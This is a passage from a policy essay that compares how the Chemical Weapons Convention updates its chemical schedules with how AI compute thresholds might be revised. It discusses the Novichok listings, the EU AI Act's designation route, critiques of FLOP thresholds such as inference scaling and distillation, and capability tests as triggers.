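Under the AI draft, the Director-General could therefore act before any harm occurred and without waiting for a government to propose anything. The OPCW's Director-General has neither power. But the new limit would last only a month if Washington or Beijing opposed it. Under the Convention, Russia's objection could delay the Novichok entries but could not defeat them. The AI draft would give each of the two main rivals a full veto, so in that respect it depends more on rivals' consent than the Convention does.

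The emergency power still makes it harder for a government to block a tighter limit quietly, because it must strike down a measure already in force rather than simply never propose one.

The draft is less clear about ordinary changes. In one article, the technical body "proposes" them, while in others it may make them, subject to a veto. If the body can only propose changes, the old figure stays in place when the Council does not vote, whereas if it can decide them, the new figure stands until someone objects. Two governments wanting to avoid a quarrel might well do nothing, so negotiators would need to settle which reading applies.

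The draft is also meant to slow the progress that makes revision necessary. It restricts research into training methods that would dramatically reduce the computation needed for powerful general-purpose AI, methods of spreading a training run across many small sites, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would either prohibit each kind of restricted research or permit it under monitoring. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques from an approved list.

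Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is necessary here because the computation needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year, and a single invention can reduce it faster than that. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A regulator who reviews the threshold once a year would be late in responding to a change that large.

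A research ban is hard to enforce because a few people with ordinary computers can work on a new approach. The technical body would therefore also test models from permitted runs to see whether a given number of FLOP produced more capability than before, and would use the results to decide whether to move the limits.

Scher and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could also borrow the Chemical Weapons Convention's easier procedure for technical changes. The procedure is a sensible model for the text of an agreement, but having it did not prompt governments to keep the chemical schedules current.

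### Ways to build revision in

A fixed review date is the mildest device, because it only obliges officials to look at the threshold at set intervals. Some evidence suggests that it helps. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a survey of American federal agencies, all of which said that periodic reviews had led to real improvements in their rules at least some of the time. Reviews were more likely to lead to improvements when the underlying science or technology was changing, and agencies were more likely to carry them out if they had a clear interval to follow.

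Nobody knows how often thresholds should be reviewed. Scholefield and colleagues describe a treaty proposal under which member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. The superintelligence draft provides for a conference every three years, though according to its commentary even three years may be too long.

A date is not enough without information, however. An upcoming treaty review prompted the OPCW's advisers to look into the Novichok agents in 2011, but they had so little reliable data that a power to change the schedules would probably have made no difference. An AI body with access to the code, data and finished model from every sizeable training run would have much better information, at least about the runs that governments declared.

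Expiry puts more pressure on governments because the figure lapses on a set date unless they renew it. Inaction never had such a consequence for the schedules. The effect depends on what replaces the lapsed figure. If nothing does, a government that dislikes the threshold only has to wait. A stricter fallback figure gives governments that prefer a loose one a reason to negotiate. The superintelligence draft has no end date and uses expiry only for emergency changes. When such a change expires, the previous figure returns, which favours whichever government preferred it.

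Lawmakers can also let an official body revise the threshold. The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure, and President Biden's executive order let the Secretary of Commerce update the American one. A California bill, SB 1047, would have given a state agency a similar power, but the governor vetoed it. The agency's figure would have had to reflect current technology and science and cover models that pose a significant risk of critical harm. A law could also limit the size of a change, for example by requiring the legislature's approval to move the figure more than tenfold in a year.

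In 2024 the US Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Congress would therefore have to grant a power of revision in plain terms.

In an emergency, a change can take effect immediately and go through the usual scrutiny afterwards. The superintelligence draft allows 30 days for this. American agencies have an equivalent, the interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends that Congress consider authorising such rules for AI. An agency can sometimes skip the comment period without this authorisation if it has "good cause", but opponents may then challenge the rule in court.

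If the OPCW's Director-General had been able to use an emergency power to list the Novichok agents on 3 July 2018, when the Scientific Advisory Board's report came out, the listing would have taken effect 705 days earlier than it did. Under the AI draft's rules, though, it would have lapsed in early August unless the Council approved it, and Russia would have had a veto.

An opt-out rule deals with that kind of obstruction differently. A change binds every country that does not reject it within a set time, and a country that rejects it exempts only itself. Some treaties already have such a rule, but the Convention has none for its schedules. Under an opt-out rule, Russia could have exempted itself from the joint Novichok proposal, which would have bound all the other members from about October 2019. But Russia was the country the other governments most wanted to bind.

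That weakness is worse for AI because so few countries matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If either country could exempt itself from a lower limit, the other would have little reason to keep to it.

Drafters can reduce the need for revision by writing broad definitions, much as family entries cover chemicals that nobody has made yet. The superintelligence draft defines AI widely enough to include approaches other than today's machine learning, because a narrower definition would reward researchers for inventing something just outside it. Its definition of a training run covers the first large run, later refinements, and practice by trial and error. Chips can do less precise calculations faster, and developers could use this to get around a threshold, so the draft counts either the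 operations performed or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

As with the schedules, a broad definition can cover things nobody meant to control. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and would need refining to leave out spellcheckers and simple image recognition.

To allow for later improvements to models, a regulator could also set the threshold below the level that seems dangerous. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. The lower threshold would cover more harmless models, but it would give officials some time before they have to revise it.

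### The case for slow revision

A threshold that moves easily is hard to plan around. If the figure can fall during a training run, a company cannot be sure beforehand whether the law will apply. Governments need notice too, since they may have to change their own laws.

Most of this is an argument for notice, which is compatible with frequent revision. A regulator could announce new figures on a fixed date each year, bring them into force some months later and exempt runs already under way. It could reserve immediate changes for emergencies. The amount of notice should depend on what the threshold does. In Heim and Koessler's scheme, a company caught by a lower figure has to notify the regulator and test its model, which is a manageable burden. Under the superintelligence draft it might have to abandon the run, so a sudden change would need a much better justification.

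Getting governments to consent is a harder problem. They agree to limits that they can foresee, but if a treaty lets an official cut the limit tenfold overnight, they have to accept rules that nobody has written yet. They may refuse to join, or they may sign and later ignore a change they dislike. Patient negotiation can win their consent. By the end of 2019, Russia had joined a consensus to list Novichok agents that it denied ever having made. If a technical body had imposed the entries in 2018, Russia might have refused to apply them.

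Allowing time for objections and negotiation added about eight months, which seems reasonable. The 21 years before anyone proposed a change brought no comparable benefit. A treaty could keep a period for objections and negotiation while letting a technical body start the process and apply an interim rule.

Bounds on the body's power would also make its decisions easier to foresee. They can't remove the difficulty altogether, because tighter bounds leave the body less able to respond to a development that nobody expected. The superintelligence draft gives the two most powerful countries a veto and everyone else a right to make recommendations. That might satisfy Washington and Beijing, but it would require a large concession from the other countries. Baker notes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones, which suggests that governments might accept a modest power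 of revision first and widen it after seeing how officials use it. But this evidence is about inspections, and governments may be more protective of the limits themselves.

A power to revise a rule easily can also be used to loosen it. Companies will use their money and expertise to press whoever sets the threshold to raise it. Scher and colleagues say that the need for consensus protects their agreement from short-term pressure to relax its limits, and it would indeed stop one government from raising them alone. They also worry that overzealous officials might impose restrictions that bring the public little benefit.

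Making the number hard to change does not keep the limit strict, however, because a fixed limit allows more capable systems as algorithms improve. A veto on lowering the number therefore helps the side that wants weaker rules. Only the draft's research ban, if it worked, would prevent this.

Lawmakers could answer both dangers by making the figure easier to lower than to raise. The technical body might lower it on its own authority, while an increase would need the Council's consensus. The draft's veto applies equally to increases and reductions, so negotiators would have to add this rule. The drawback is that as computation gets cheaper, a figure that is hard to raise will cover more and more small developers, including some whose models experts have come to regard as safe.

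## The view that a general prohibition should carry the weight

A power to revise a threshold matters most when nothing else restricts the things that fall below it. But the general-purpose criterion covered the Novichok agents from the day the Convention took effect, so the attack in Salisbury was as illegal in March 2018 as it would have been 27 months later, when the new entries came into force. Any member that held the agents as weapons also had to declare them, listed or not. Kelle records that in 2018 Britain accused Russia of failing for many years to declare weapons programmes that dated from the 1970s. The out-of-date schedules did weaken the routine checks, because the Salisbury agent fell outside the declarations that laboratories and factories make about scheduled chemicals, and inspectors had no routine reason to look for it.

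The general ban on chemical weapons still applied during the 23-year delay in updating the schedules. This suggests that legislators could write a general rule about dangerous AI systems and use a FLOP threshold only to decide whom to examine first.

### Why no list is enough

Kelle accepts that the schedules are useful for inspection but denies that they can deal with the whole threat. Adding an entry helps inspectors catch up with a poison that somebody has already identified, but a chemist can then make another. Nobody can even list every chemical the schedules cover today, because some family entries include an unlimited number.

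Kelle would rather strengthen the general rule, known as the general-purpose criterion. Governments negotiated most of the Convention in the 1980s with wars between states in mind, and its text does not mention terrorists. Kelle worries that if governments keep finding poison useful for assassinations, the norm against chemical weapons will weaken. He wanted member states to declare that the criterion reaches beyond war between states, either at the Convention's review conference in May 2023 or in a separate statement. His precedent was the working group on terrorism that the OPCW's Executive Council set up in December 2001, three months after the attacks on New York and Washington, without amending the Convention.

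The 2023 review ended without an agreed document, as the one in 2018 had. According to Costanzi, most delegations said they agreed on most of the draft, and many blamed the shortage of time, since the meeting lasted five days instead of the usual two weeks. A general prohibition applies to a new poison without anyone's consent, but governments still have to agree to clarify what it means.

Costanzi argues that the treaty is sturdier than its schedules. He counts the general-purpose criterion among the treaty's main pillars because it covers weapons that nobody knew of during the negotiations. He also calls Syria perhaps the clearest example of the treaty's success, which he admits sounds paradoxical. Researchers in Berlin counted 1,444 deaths in 38 chemical attacks before Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and 517 deaths in 311 attacks afterwards. The average fell from 38 deaths per attack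 to fewer than two.

Those figures are stronger evidence for inspection than for the general ban. A single attack with the nerve agent sarin, at Ghouta, caused most of the earlier deaths. Costanzi credits the later improvement to the OPCW-supervised destruction of Syria's declared stockpile of more than 1,300 tonnes of agents and ingredients. The general ban covered the chlorine attacks that followed but did not prevent them.

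Costanzi also wants the lists expanded to cover the missing Novichok agents, more of the toxins that living things produce, and the chemicals that the human body uses to regulate itself. He claims only that the treaty can survive poor lists, which is weaker than claiming that the lists do not matter.

### Adapting without new entries

*Looking ahead*, an unsigned essay on a blog about the victims of chemical warfare, goes further. It also says that the schedules need a thorough review, but that international politics will probably make one very difficult. It recommends that the OPCW and its laboratories shift their attention towards unlisted chemicals, with few or no amendments to the schedules. An anonymous essay carries little authority, but its suggestion can be checked against what the OPCW has already done.

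The laboratories offer the best support for this view, because they identified the Salisbury agent in 2018 and the agent used on Alexei Navalny in 2020, although neither was on a schedule at the time. One of them had a slight advantage because its scientists had published measurements in 2016 of a compound they called a Novichok, according to Kelle.

The OPCW's reference database supports the view less well. Laboratories compare a sample's chemical signature with those stored in the database, so a missing entry makes identification harder. In 2018 the Scientific Advisory Board urged the OPCW to make data on the new nerve agents available to its laboratories. The Executive Council approved additions in March 2021 and March 2022, after governments had put the chemicals on Schedule 1, so the additions did not replace the change to the lists.

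Member states have also given the OPCW new tasks by majority vote. In June 2018 they authorised it to identify who was responsible for a chemical attack, when before it could only establish whether one had happened. *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018) reports that the proposal needed two-thirds of the votes and passed by 82 to 24, despite Russian and Iranian opposition. Kelle notes that the Convention's text does not explicitly provide for the team that does this work, or for two other teams the OPCW created for Syria.

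A decision of 1 December 2021 comes closest to revising the ban without changing the schedules. It concerns chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as opioids, which police could spray as an aerosol to knock people out. The Convention permits the use of chemicals for law enforcement, and the schedules include only one chemical of this kind, the hallucinogen BZ. A government could therefore have developed an opioid weapon and called it police equipment. Member states responded by declaring that spraying such chemicals is inconsistent with the law enforcement purposes the treaty permits. OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) stresses "the comprehensive nature of the prohibitions" and states that they are not limited to listed chemicals.

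The vote was 85 to 10, according to the US State Department's account in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. A conventional listing would have needed a name or structure for each chemical or family, but the decision needed neither. Russia's envoy objected to this, telling TASS that the text did not specify which chemicals it meant and that about 10,000 such substances have uses in farming, medicine and elsewhere. The objection has some force for a company that wants to know whether its chemicals are covered, but less for a police force, since the decision concerns spraying the chemicals at people and leaves their medical use alone.

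This route was no quicker than amending the schedules. Switzerland (2022), which asked for the vote, referred to "many years of discussions" and regretted that consensus was impossible. The OPCW Executive Council had approved its own version nearly nine months before the vote. States that lose a contested vote can also keep disputing the decision. Russia maintains that this one contradicts the Convention, but it cannot easily say the same about the Novichok entries because it joined the consensus on them.

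### What the OPCW's advisers want to do about AI

The Convention requires the OPCW to have a Scientific Advisory Board. *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change* (Clapham and Hotchkiss, 2025) says that no other disarmament treaty requires such a board. The board's 25 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. They can study whatever seems relevant, but they can only advise.

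In 2025 a working group of the Board, with 15 members from 14 countries, studied artificial intelligence. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the group's 16 recommendations, none of which is to change the schedules or the way governments revise them. But the group thinks the lists have gaps. It writes that thousands of possible relatives of known chemical weapons may be about as lethal and fall outside present controls. It also warns that software for planning chemical syntheses could find a way to make a listed agent from unlisted ingredients.

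The working group recommends that the OPCW's staff explore using the same kinds of software to map these chemicals first. A model can predict how toxic a compound would be, how readily it would evaporate and what signature it would leave in a laboratory instrument. The OPCW could then prepare detectors and protective equipment before an attack. Listing a chemical does not provide this information. The working group says public information about the four entries added in 2020 remains scarce, which makes it harder for the OPCW to choose the right equipment.

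The working group adds that such predictions might identify candidates for future amendments. Although the group does not spell this out, predictions about unlisted poisons could also guide the laboratories while staying confidential. A schedule has to be public because companies need to know what to declare, and fear of publicity helped keep the Novichok agents off the original lists. The OPCW would have to guard the predictions well, because they would also be a catalogue of promising weapons.

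Other recommendations are meant to help detect a harmful purpose early. The working group wants a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual queries on synthesis-planning services, anonymous access for sensitive requests, and production of toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. It also wants the OPCW to keep track of companies that offer such software, especially those that do not check who their users are. Anyone relying on a general ban needs such signals because the ban does not specify where to inspect.

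### The limits of a purpose test

The general-purpose criterion is easiest to apply after someone has been poisoned, because the use reveals the purpose. It can also work earlier, since a government that holds several kilograms of an unlisted nerve agent with no commercial use will struggle to explain the quantity. But someone first has to find the stockpile, and routine inspections are not designed to look for it.

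The Convention's remedy is the challenge inspection, but *Looking ahead* observes that no member has ever requested one. It recommends that governments make them routine. Kelle, however, doubts that a challenge inspection could have tied Russia to the attack on Navalny, and he is certain that asking for one would have deepened the split among member states.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is a rough test of a general prohibition with no inspection system and no organisation to administer it. It bans its weapons in terms similar in generality to those of the chemical treaty. Clapham and Hotchkiss note that its text is less than four pages long, against 167 for the chemical treaty. The Soviet Union joined the convention and ran a large secret germ weapons programme anyway, though inspectors might not have detected it either.

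With the searchable database that Costanzi and Koblentz want, a customs officer who is not a chemist could check whether a molecule is on a schedule. Kelle cautions that somebody would have to make such software usable by non-chemists and that governments would have to agree on how to test it. Even then, the database would not show what the buyer plans to do with the chemical.

The schedules also have uses unrelated to inspections, and *Looking ahead* lists several. National export controls build on them, the OPCW uses them to set the tests its laboratories must pass, and no scheduled chemical can count as a riot control agent. An unlisted poison can therefore escape attention at a border or in a laboratory's training as well as at a chemical plant.

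Russia's conduct since 2018 is a harder case for anyone who trusts the general ban. After the attack on Navalny, other members asked Russia formal questions and got no real answers. The Trench's *OPCW* records that Britain complained, at the session that adopted the decision on aerosols, that Russia was attacking other states and the OPCW's staff instead of replying. Kelle wrote that by 2022 the governments that had asked the questions seemed to have decided not to press further for the time being.

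A listing would not necessarily have done better. In 2017 assassins in Malaysia killed Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, with VX, a nerve agent that had been on Schedule 1 from the beginning. North Korea is not a member of the Convention, so the Convention's inspections and procedures for questioning members did not apply there. Syria was a member, and in 2021 the Conference suspended some of its rights. The Syrian and Russian cases differed more because of how far other governments were willing to go than because of which chemicals were listed.

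### Europe's route below 10^25 FLOP

The European Union's AI Act already combines a general test with a figure. The test under Article 51 is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities". A model above the 10^25 figure is presumed to have them, but its developer may argue that it is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the figure if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

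Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider. To see how they work, suppose a company builds a general assistant with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It trains the model on 9.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (9.5 × 10^12), or about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, two-fifths of the EU's figure of 10^25. If better methods have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, the model should be about as able as one trained with 10^25 FLOP a year earlier.

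| Annex XIII criterion | The hypothetical model | Bearing on designation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 70 billion | Little on its own |
| Quality or size of the training data | 9.5 trillion tokens, with carefully chosen chemistry data | In favour, if quality makes up for size |
| Training compute | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | Against |
| Types of input and output | Text and chemical structures | In favour, since the criterion takes account of specialised types |
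| Test results, autonomy and access to tools | Equals the best models at planning chemical syntheses, but trails them elsewhere | Mixed |
| Reach among businesses | 12,000 registered business users in the EU | In favour, because the Act presumes a high impact from 10,000 |
| Registered end-users | 300,000 | Unclear, because the Act gives no figure |

The annex assigns no weights, so the Commission would have to use its judgment. It could probably justify designating this model, mainly because of its skill in chemistry and its reach. The company would then have the same duties as one whose model had passed 10^25 FLOP. It could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons.

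Suppose instead that the model has only 400 business users and is as good at chemistry as the best models were two years ago. Designation becomes much harder to defend, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. When the leading models improve, an older ability can stop counting as high-impact even if it is as useful to a poisoner as before. The Convention avoids this problem because it defines a toxic chemical by its effects on people and animals, not by comparison with the deadliest known poison. A moving standard makes some sense for AI because society may learn to defend itself against older abilities, though this is not guaranteed.

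Under the general-purpose criterion, an unlisted nerve agent held as a weapon is illegal from the start, whereas under the European route an undesignated model below the threshold is lawful and, unless it plainly has high-impact capabilities, its developer owes none of the extra duties until the Commission acts. Designation therefore resembles adding one chemical to a schedule, except that a single official body can do it without waiting for a government to propose it, a power that would have been useful for the chemical schedules in 2018.

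Timing is the weak point. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a training run will exceed 10^25 FLOP. For a smaller model, the Commission would probably depend on test results and user numbers, most of which appear only after release. The company cannot be sure in advance how such a model will be classified either, because its engineers can calculate FLOP but cannot predict how officials will weigh seven criteria.

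### Purposes and abilities

A closer AI equivalent of the general-purpose criterion would forbid building or using a system except for permitted purposes. It would suit cases like MegaSyn, a drug-design tool that became dangerous when researchers set it to look for poisons. For chemical weapons, though, such a rule would add little, because the Convention already forbids developing them by any method, including with AI.

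Most worry about advanced AI concerns developers with acceptable purposes. A company may build a model to help chemists and find that it also helps poisoners. It may also lose control of a system it meant to be safe. In either case the danger comes from what the model can do, and asking about the company's intentions would not reveal it.

The second half of the criterion, which depends less on intentions, allows a holder with a lawful purpose to keep only the types and quantities of a chemical that fit that purpose. Under an AI version, a regulator would check whether a model's abilities fit its declared use. A customer-service assistant does not need to be able to plan the synthesis of a nerve agent, so the regulator could require its developer to remove that ability or block access to it. The test works poorly for a general-purpose model, because its developer can claim almost any ability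 as part of the purpose. Quantity also has no natural equivalent for models. A laboratory can keep a gram of poison for research when a tonne would be suspicious, but a single copy of a model can serve one researcher or, with enough computers, a million people.

Regulators could also ask about the user's purpose. The OPCW's working group on AI lists three possible safeguards for software that plans chemical syntheses. Vendors could check who their users are and, where appropriate, what they want the software for; block attempts to design prohibited chemicals; and test a model before release for abilities that would greatly help someone cause mass harm. The working group evidently sees a use for both purpose tests, such as the first safeguard, and capability tests, such as the last.

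Checks on users work only while the vendor controls access. The working group notes that people can run some open-source tools on their own computers, where no vendor sees the queries. For those tools, the decision to release is the last chance to apply a safeguard, and no one yet knows who will use them or why.

Lawmakers could forbid the release of any model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass harm, whatever its purpose. Such a rule would not go out of date as a FLOP threshold does, and courts could apply it to kinds of AI that nobody has invented yet. The threat of liability might also make developers careful. But to enforce the rule before release, a regulator would need evidence of what a model can do, and so would have to decide which models to test and which results are bad enough to block release. If the regulator waited until after release, a court could punish the developer,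 but nobody could recall the copies already distributed.

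## The view that no compute figure can be kept current, and what would replace it

Whoever enforces a general rule about dangerous AI still has to choose which models to test, and the European Union chooses them mainly by training compute. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) argued that no fixed compute threshold can remain a good way to choose them for long. At the time, Hooker headed the research lab of Cohere, a company that builds language models, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* turned her essay into advice for policymakers. One of the small models she praises for beating larger rivals is Cohere's own Command R, so her examples deserve a careful look.

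### The case against any fixed number

Hooker starts with cut-offs that have lasted, such as the fixed numbers doctors use to diagnose diabetes and to decide which newborns need extra care. Those numbers stay useful because the measurements they apply to vary across the population in much the same way every year.

A few models use far more training compute than the rest, and the performance that a given amount produces keeps changing as developers find better data, training methods and designs. A compute threshold that separated risky models from harmless ones this year would correspond to a different level of performance next year.

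Hooker also doubts that anyone can pick the right number. Scaling laws do not predict when a model will acquire a particular skill. Skill at writing code has risen fairly smoothly over a ten-billion-fold increase in compute, while other skills have risen erratically. Researchers often fit these laws to fewer than 100 models, because each data point requires an expensive training run. Policymakers need precise long-range forecasts, and scaling laws are least reliable for those. According to Hooker, no government that adopted 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP explained why it had not chosen a larger or smaller figure.

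Her best-known examples are small models that beat big ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. These examples are weaker evidence about FLOP than they seem, because a small model trained on a huge amount of data can use as much compute as a large model trained on less.

Her biological example is stronger. President Biden's executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. A model called xTrimoPGLM soon exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, in which case the general threshold, a thousand times higher, would apply.

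Two 2026 papers by Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, extend the argument. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists ways for developers to get the same capability from less training compute, and concludes that regulators will have to keep adjusting any threshold and eventually add tests of what models can do. *Beyond Training* calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". Both papers mostly review other people's research, so they add more problems to the list than new measurements.

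Hooker would still keep compute as one component of a broader index, and Ansari considers it a useful first screen.

### What a training count leaves out

The largest omission is inference compute. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and they do better when they have more computation to reason with. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute:

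effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's figure, and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute should perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. To match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, it would need only about 27 times the usual inference compute.

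The rule is approximate, since Ord notes that extra inference helps most with problems whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics and programming, and that many techniques stop helping beyond some point. But that point has been rising, and OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. A malicious user would need to pay for that much compute only on the few questions that mattered.

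Regulators cannot easily add inference compute to the count because, unlike training compute, it depends on what each user later does with the model. Ord suggests that they could keep the 10^26 threshold for ordinary models and set a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models that have learned to benefit from long reasoning. He admits this would be more complicated and leave more borderline cases.

A model can also learn from another model's outputs, a technique called distillation. A developer could train a large "teacher" above the threshold, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller "student" that stays below. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting the teacher's compute toward the student's total, as the European Commission has also proposed. But the paper would exclude openly available resources, so a developer who trained a student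 on the outputs of somebody else's open model would presumably count only the student's own training.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, is even harder to track because it typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute and anyone with a copy of an open model can do it. Hooker adds that people can improve a finished model with almost no training, by connecting it to a search engine or pasting whole books into its input. Someone could supply sensitive biological data in the same way.

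FLOP may turn out to be the wrong unit, because a new architecture (the basic design of a model) can change how much performance each FLOP yields. Compute is already hard to count for some designs. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parts for each piece of text, and Hooker found no guidance in the rules on whether to count the training of every part. She also found none on products that pass a question through several models in turn.

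Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add cases that engineers may soon face. If a model keeps learning after release, its training never ends, and counting all of that training could eventually put almost any widely used model over the threshold. If a model above the threshold helps to invent a more efficient architecture, regulators would have to decide whether some of its compute counts toward a model built on that architecture. Lawmakers could answer such questions, but jurisdictions might answer them differently, so the same model could be covered in one American state and exempt in another.

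### GPT-5 and the model before it

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than its predecessor. Every earlier model in the series had taken more than the one before, usually about 100 times as much for each whole version number. OpenAI publishes no exact figures, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computation, considers it very likely that GPT-5 took less.

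Most of a model's compute used to go into pre-training, the first stage, in which it learns from a large body of text. Post-training, the stage that follows, used about a hundredth as much. In 2024 researchers found ways to teach models to reason during post-training, which let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched by one with $20 million of pre-training and the same spending on post-training. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and applied the new methods to a smaller model, because testing them on one the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken too long.

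Until then, defenders of compute thresholds could argue, as Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* observed, that the best language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. GPT-5 broke this pattern. Epoch AI also found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. The American threshold of 10^26 was about five times GPT-4's compute, so most of the leading models it was meant for would not have reached it.

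The same facts are a weaker objection to the EU's figure. GPT-4 was already above 10^25, so the figure would still cover a model trained with the same compute or somewhat more, even if that model outperformed a larger one. Compute also still mattered. Epoch AI's estimate covers only the final training run, while OpenAI's yearly spending on compute for research and development, much of it for experiments, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, because the gains that post-training offered for little extra compute could not continue for much more than a year.

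### Why compute still has defenders

In their reply to Hooker, Heim and Koessler accept some of her objections but say that she "lacks nuance" about what the thresholds are for, since they want to use compute only to select models for a closer look. They also agree that capability tests and risk estimates would track danger better. But a first filter has to be available early and easy to apply, and those measures are neither. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, but can easily count users only after release.

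Ball and Ramakrishnan want to abandon compute triggers, but they concede that nobody has yet found another property of a model that is a better proxy for its risk.

Part of the defence is now weaker, though. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because later refinements usually took about 1 per cent as much, and at most about 14 per cent in the cases they knew. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 per cent of total compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1 per cent of pre-training compute to an equal amount in eight months, if pre-training compute stayed constant.

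Heim and Koessler answer disputes over exactly what to count by noting that the compute behind the largest models grows about fourfold a year, so an error of 20 per cent matters only for models close to the threshold. That is fair, but leaving out a hidden teacher model or a large amount of inference is a more serious error, since either can change the effective total by a factor of ten or more.

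Compute was an unusually convenient measure while pre-training drove most progress. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that companies needed scarce chips and large amounts of energy, so regulators could see who was building large models and roughly predict how capable they would be. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), although it supports regulating AI through compute, acknowledges that progress in hardware and software will gradually weaken many of the measures it describes.

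It is worse for a compute threshold to miss a dangerous model than to cover harmless ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If most of them are harmless, the regulator wastes time and small companies fill in needless forms, but raising the threshold would solve that. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, nobody is obliged to test it, and the regulator may never learn that the threshold was wrong. Inspectors who looked only for scheduled chemicals had the same difficulty with the Novichok agents.

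### A threshold that moves by itself

Hooker proposes replacing the fixed compute threshold with a fixed share of models to examine each year. Regulators would rank models on an index of several measures, including compute and tests for the risks that worry them most, and concentrate on the top 5 to 10 per cent. They could rank biological models separately, so that small specialist models would not be overlooked among much larger general-purpose ones.

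Governments already use figures that adjust in this way. The United States raises the dollar limit for exempt consumer loans each year in line with prices. The European Union counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60 per cent of the median, so the line moves as wages grow.

This would work well for managing a regulator's workload, since officials would examine only 10 to 20 models if 200 new ones appeared in a year. But the number of dangerous models could vary from year to year. The top 10 per cent might all be harmless one year, while in another the 30th-ranked model out of 200 might be able to help a poisoner. Developers also could not tell in advance whether a model would be covered, because that would depend on what their competitors released. And officials would still have to revise the index, which Hooker says should change as governments' concerns do.

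The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also wants a definition that changes with the technology, but one based on capability. The law would then cover the models at today's frontier and not everything above "yesterday's compute threshold". This approach requires tests good enough to show where the frontier is.

### How a test becomes a trigger

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a comparison between some quantity and a set value. Compute can already be counted in FLOP, but somebody has to construct a measure of capability before it can be used for regulation.

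Suppose a law covers any model that could substantially help a non-expert make a nerve agent. Testers cannot safely let people try, so they choose substitute tasks, such as difficult questions about laboratory work, and set a pass mark, perhaps the average score of trained chemists. They must also decide how many attempts the model gets, how much inference compute and which tools it may use, and whether to switch off the company's safeguards. Any of these choices can change the result, even if the wording of the law stays the same. The law must also say when testing takes place and what a company must do if its model passes.

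A recent result shows how much a model's score can depend on the test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software. It scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what stays in the model's context. A law covering models that score 80 per cent or more would have applied to this one only with the second set of software.

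Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that lawmakers can define the right capabilities yet. Experts still disagree about which properties would be alarming and how to measure them. Dangerous properties are also likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. A trigger that requires clear proof of danger would therefore miss the period when they think regulation should be used to gather evidence.

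### How long the tests last

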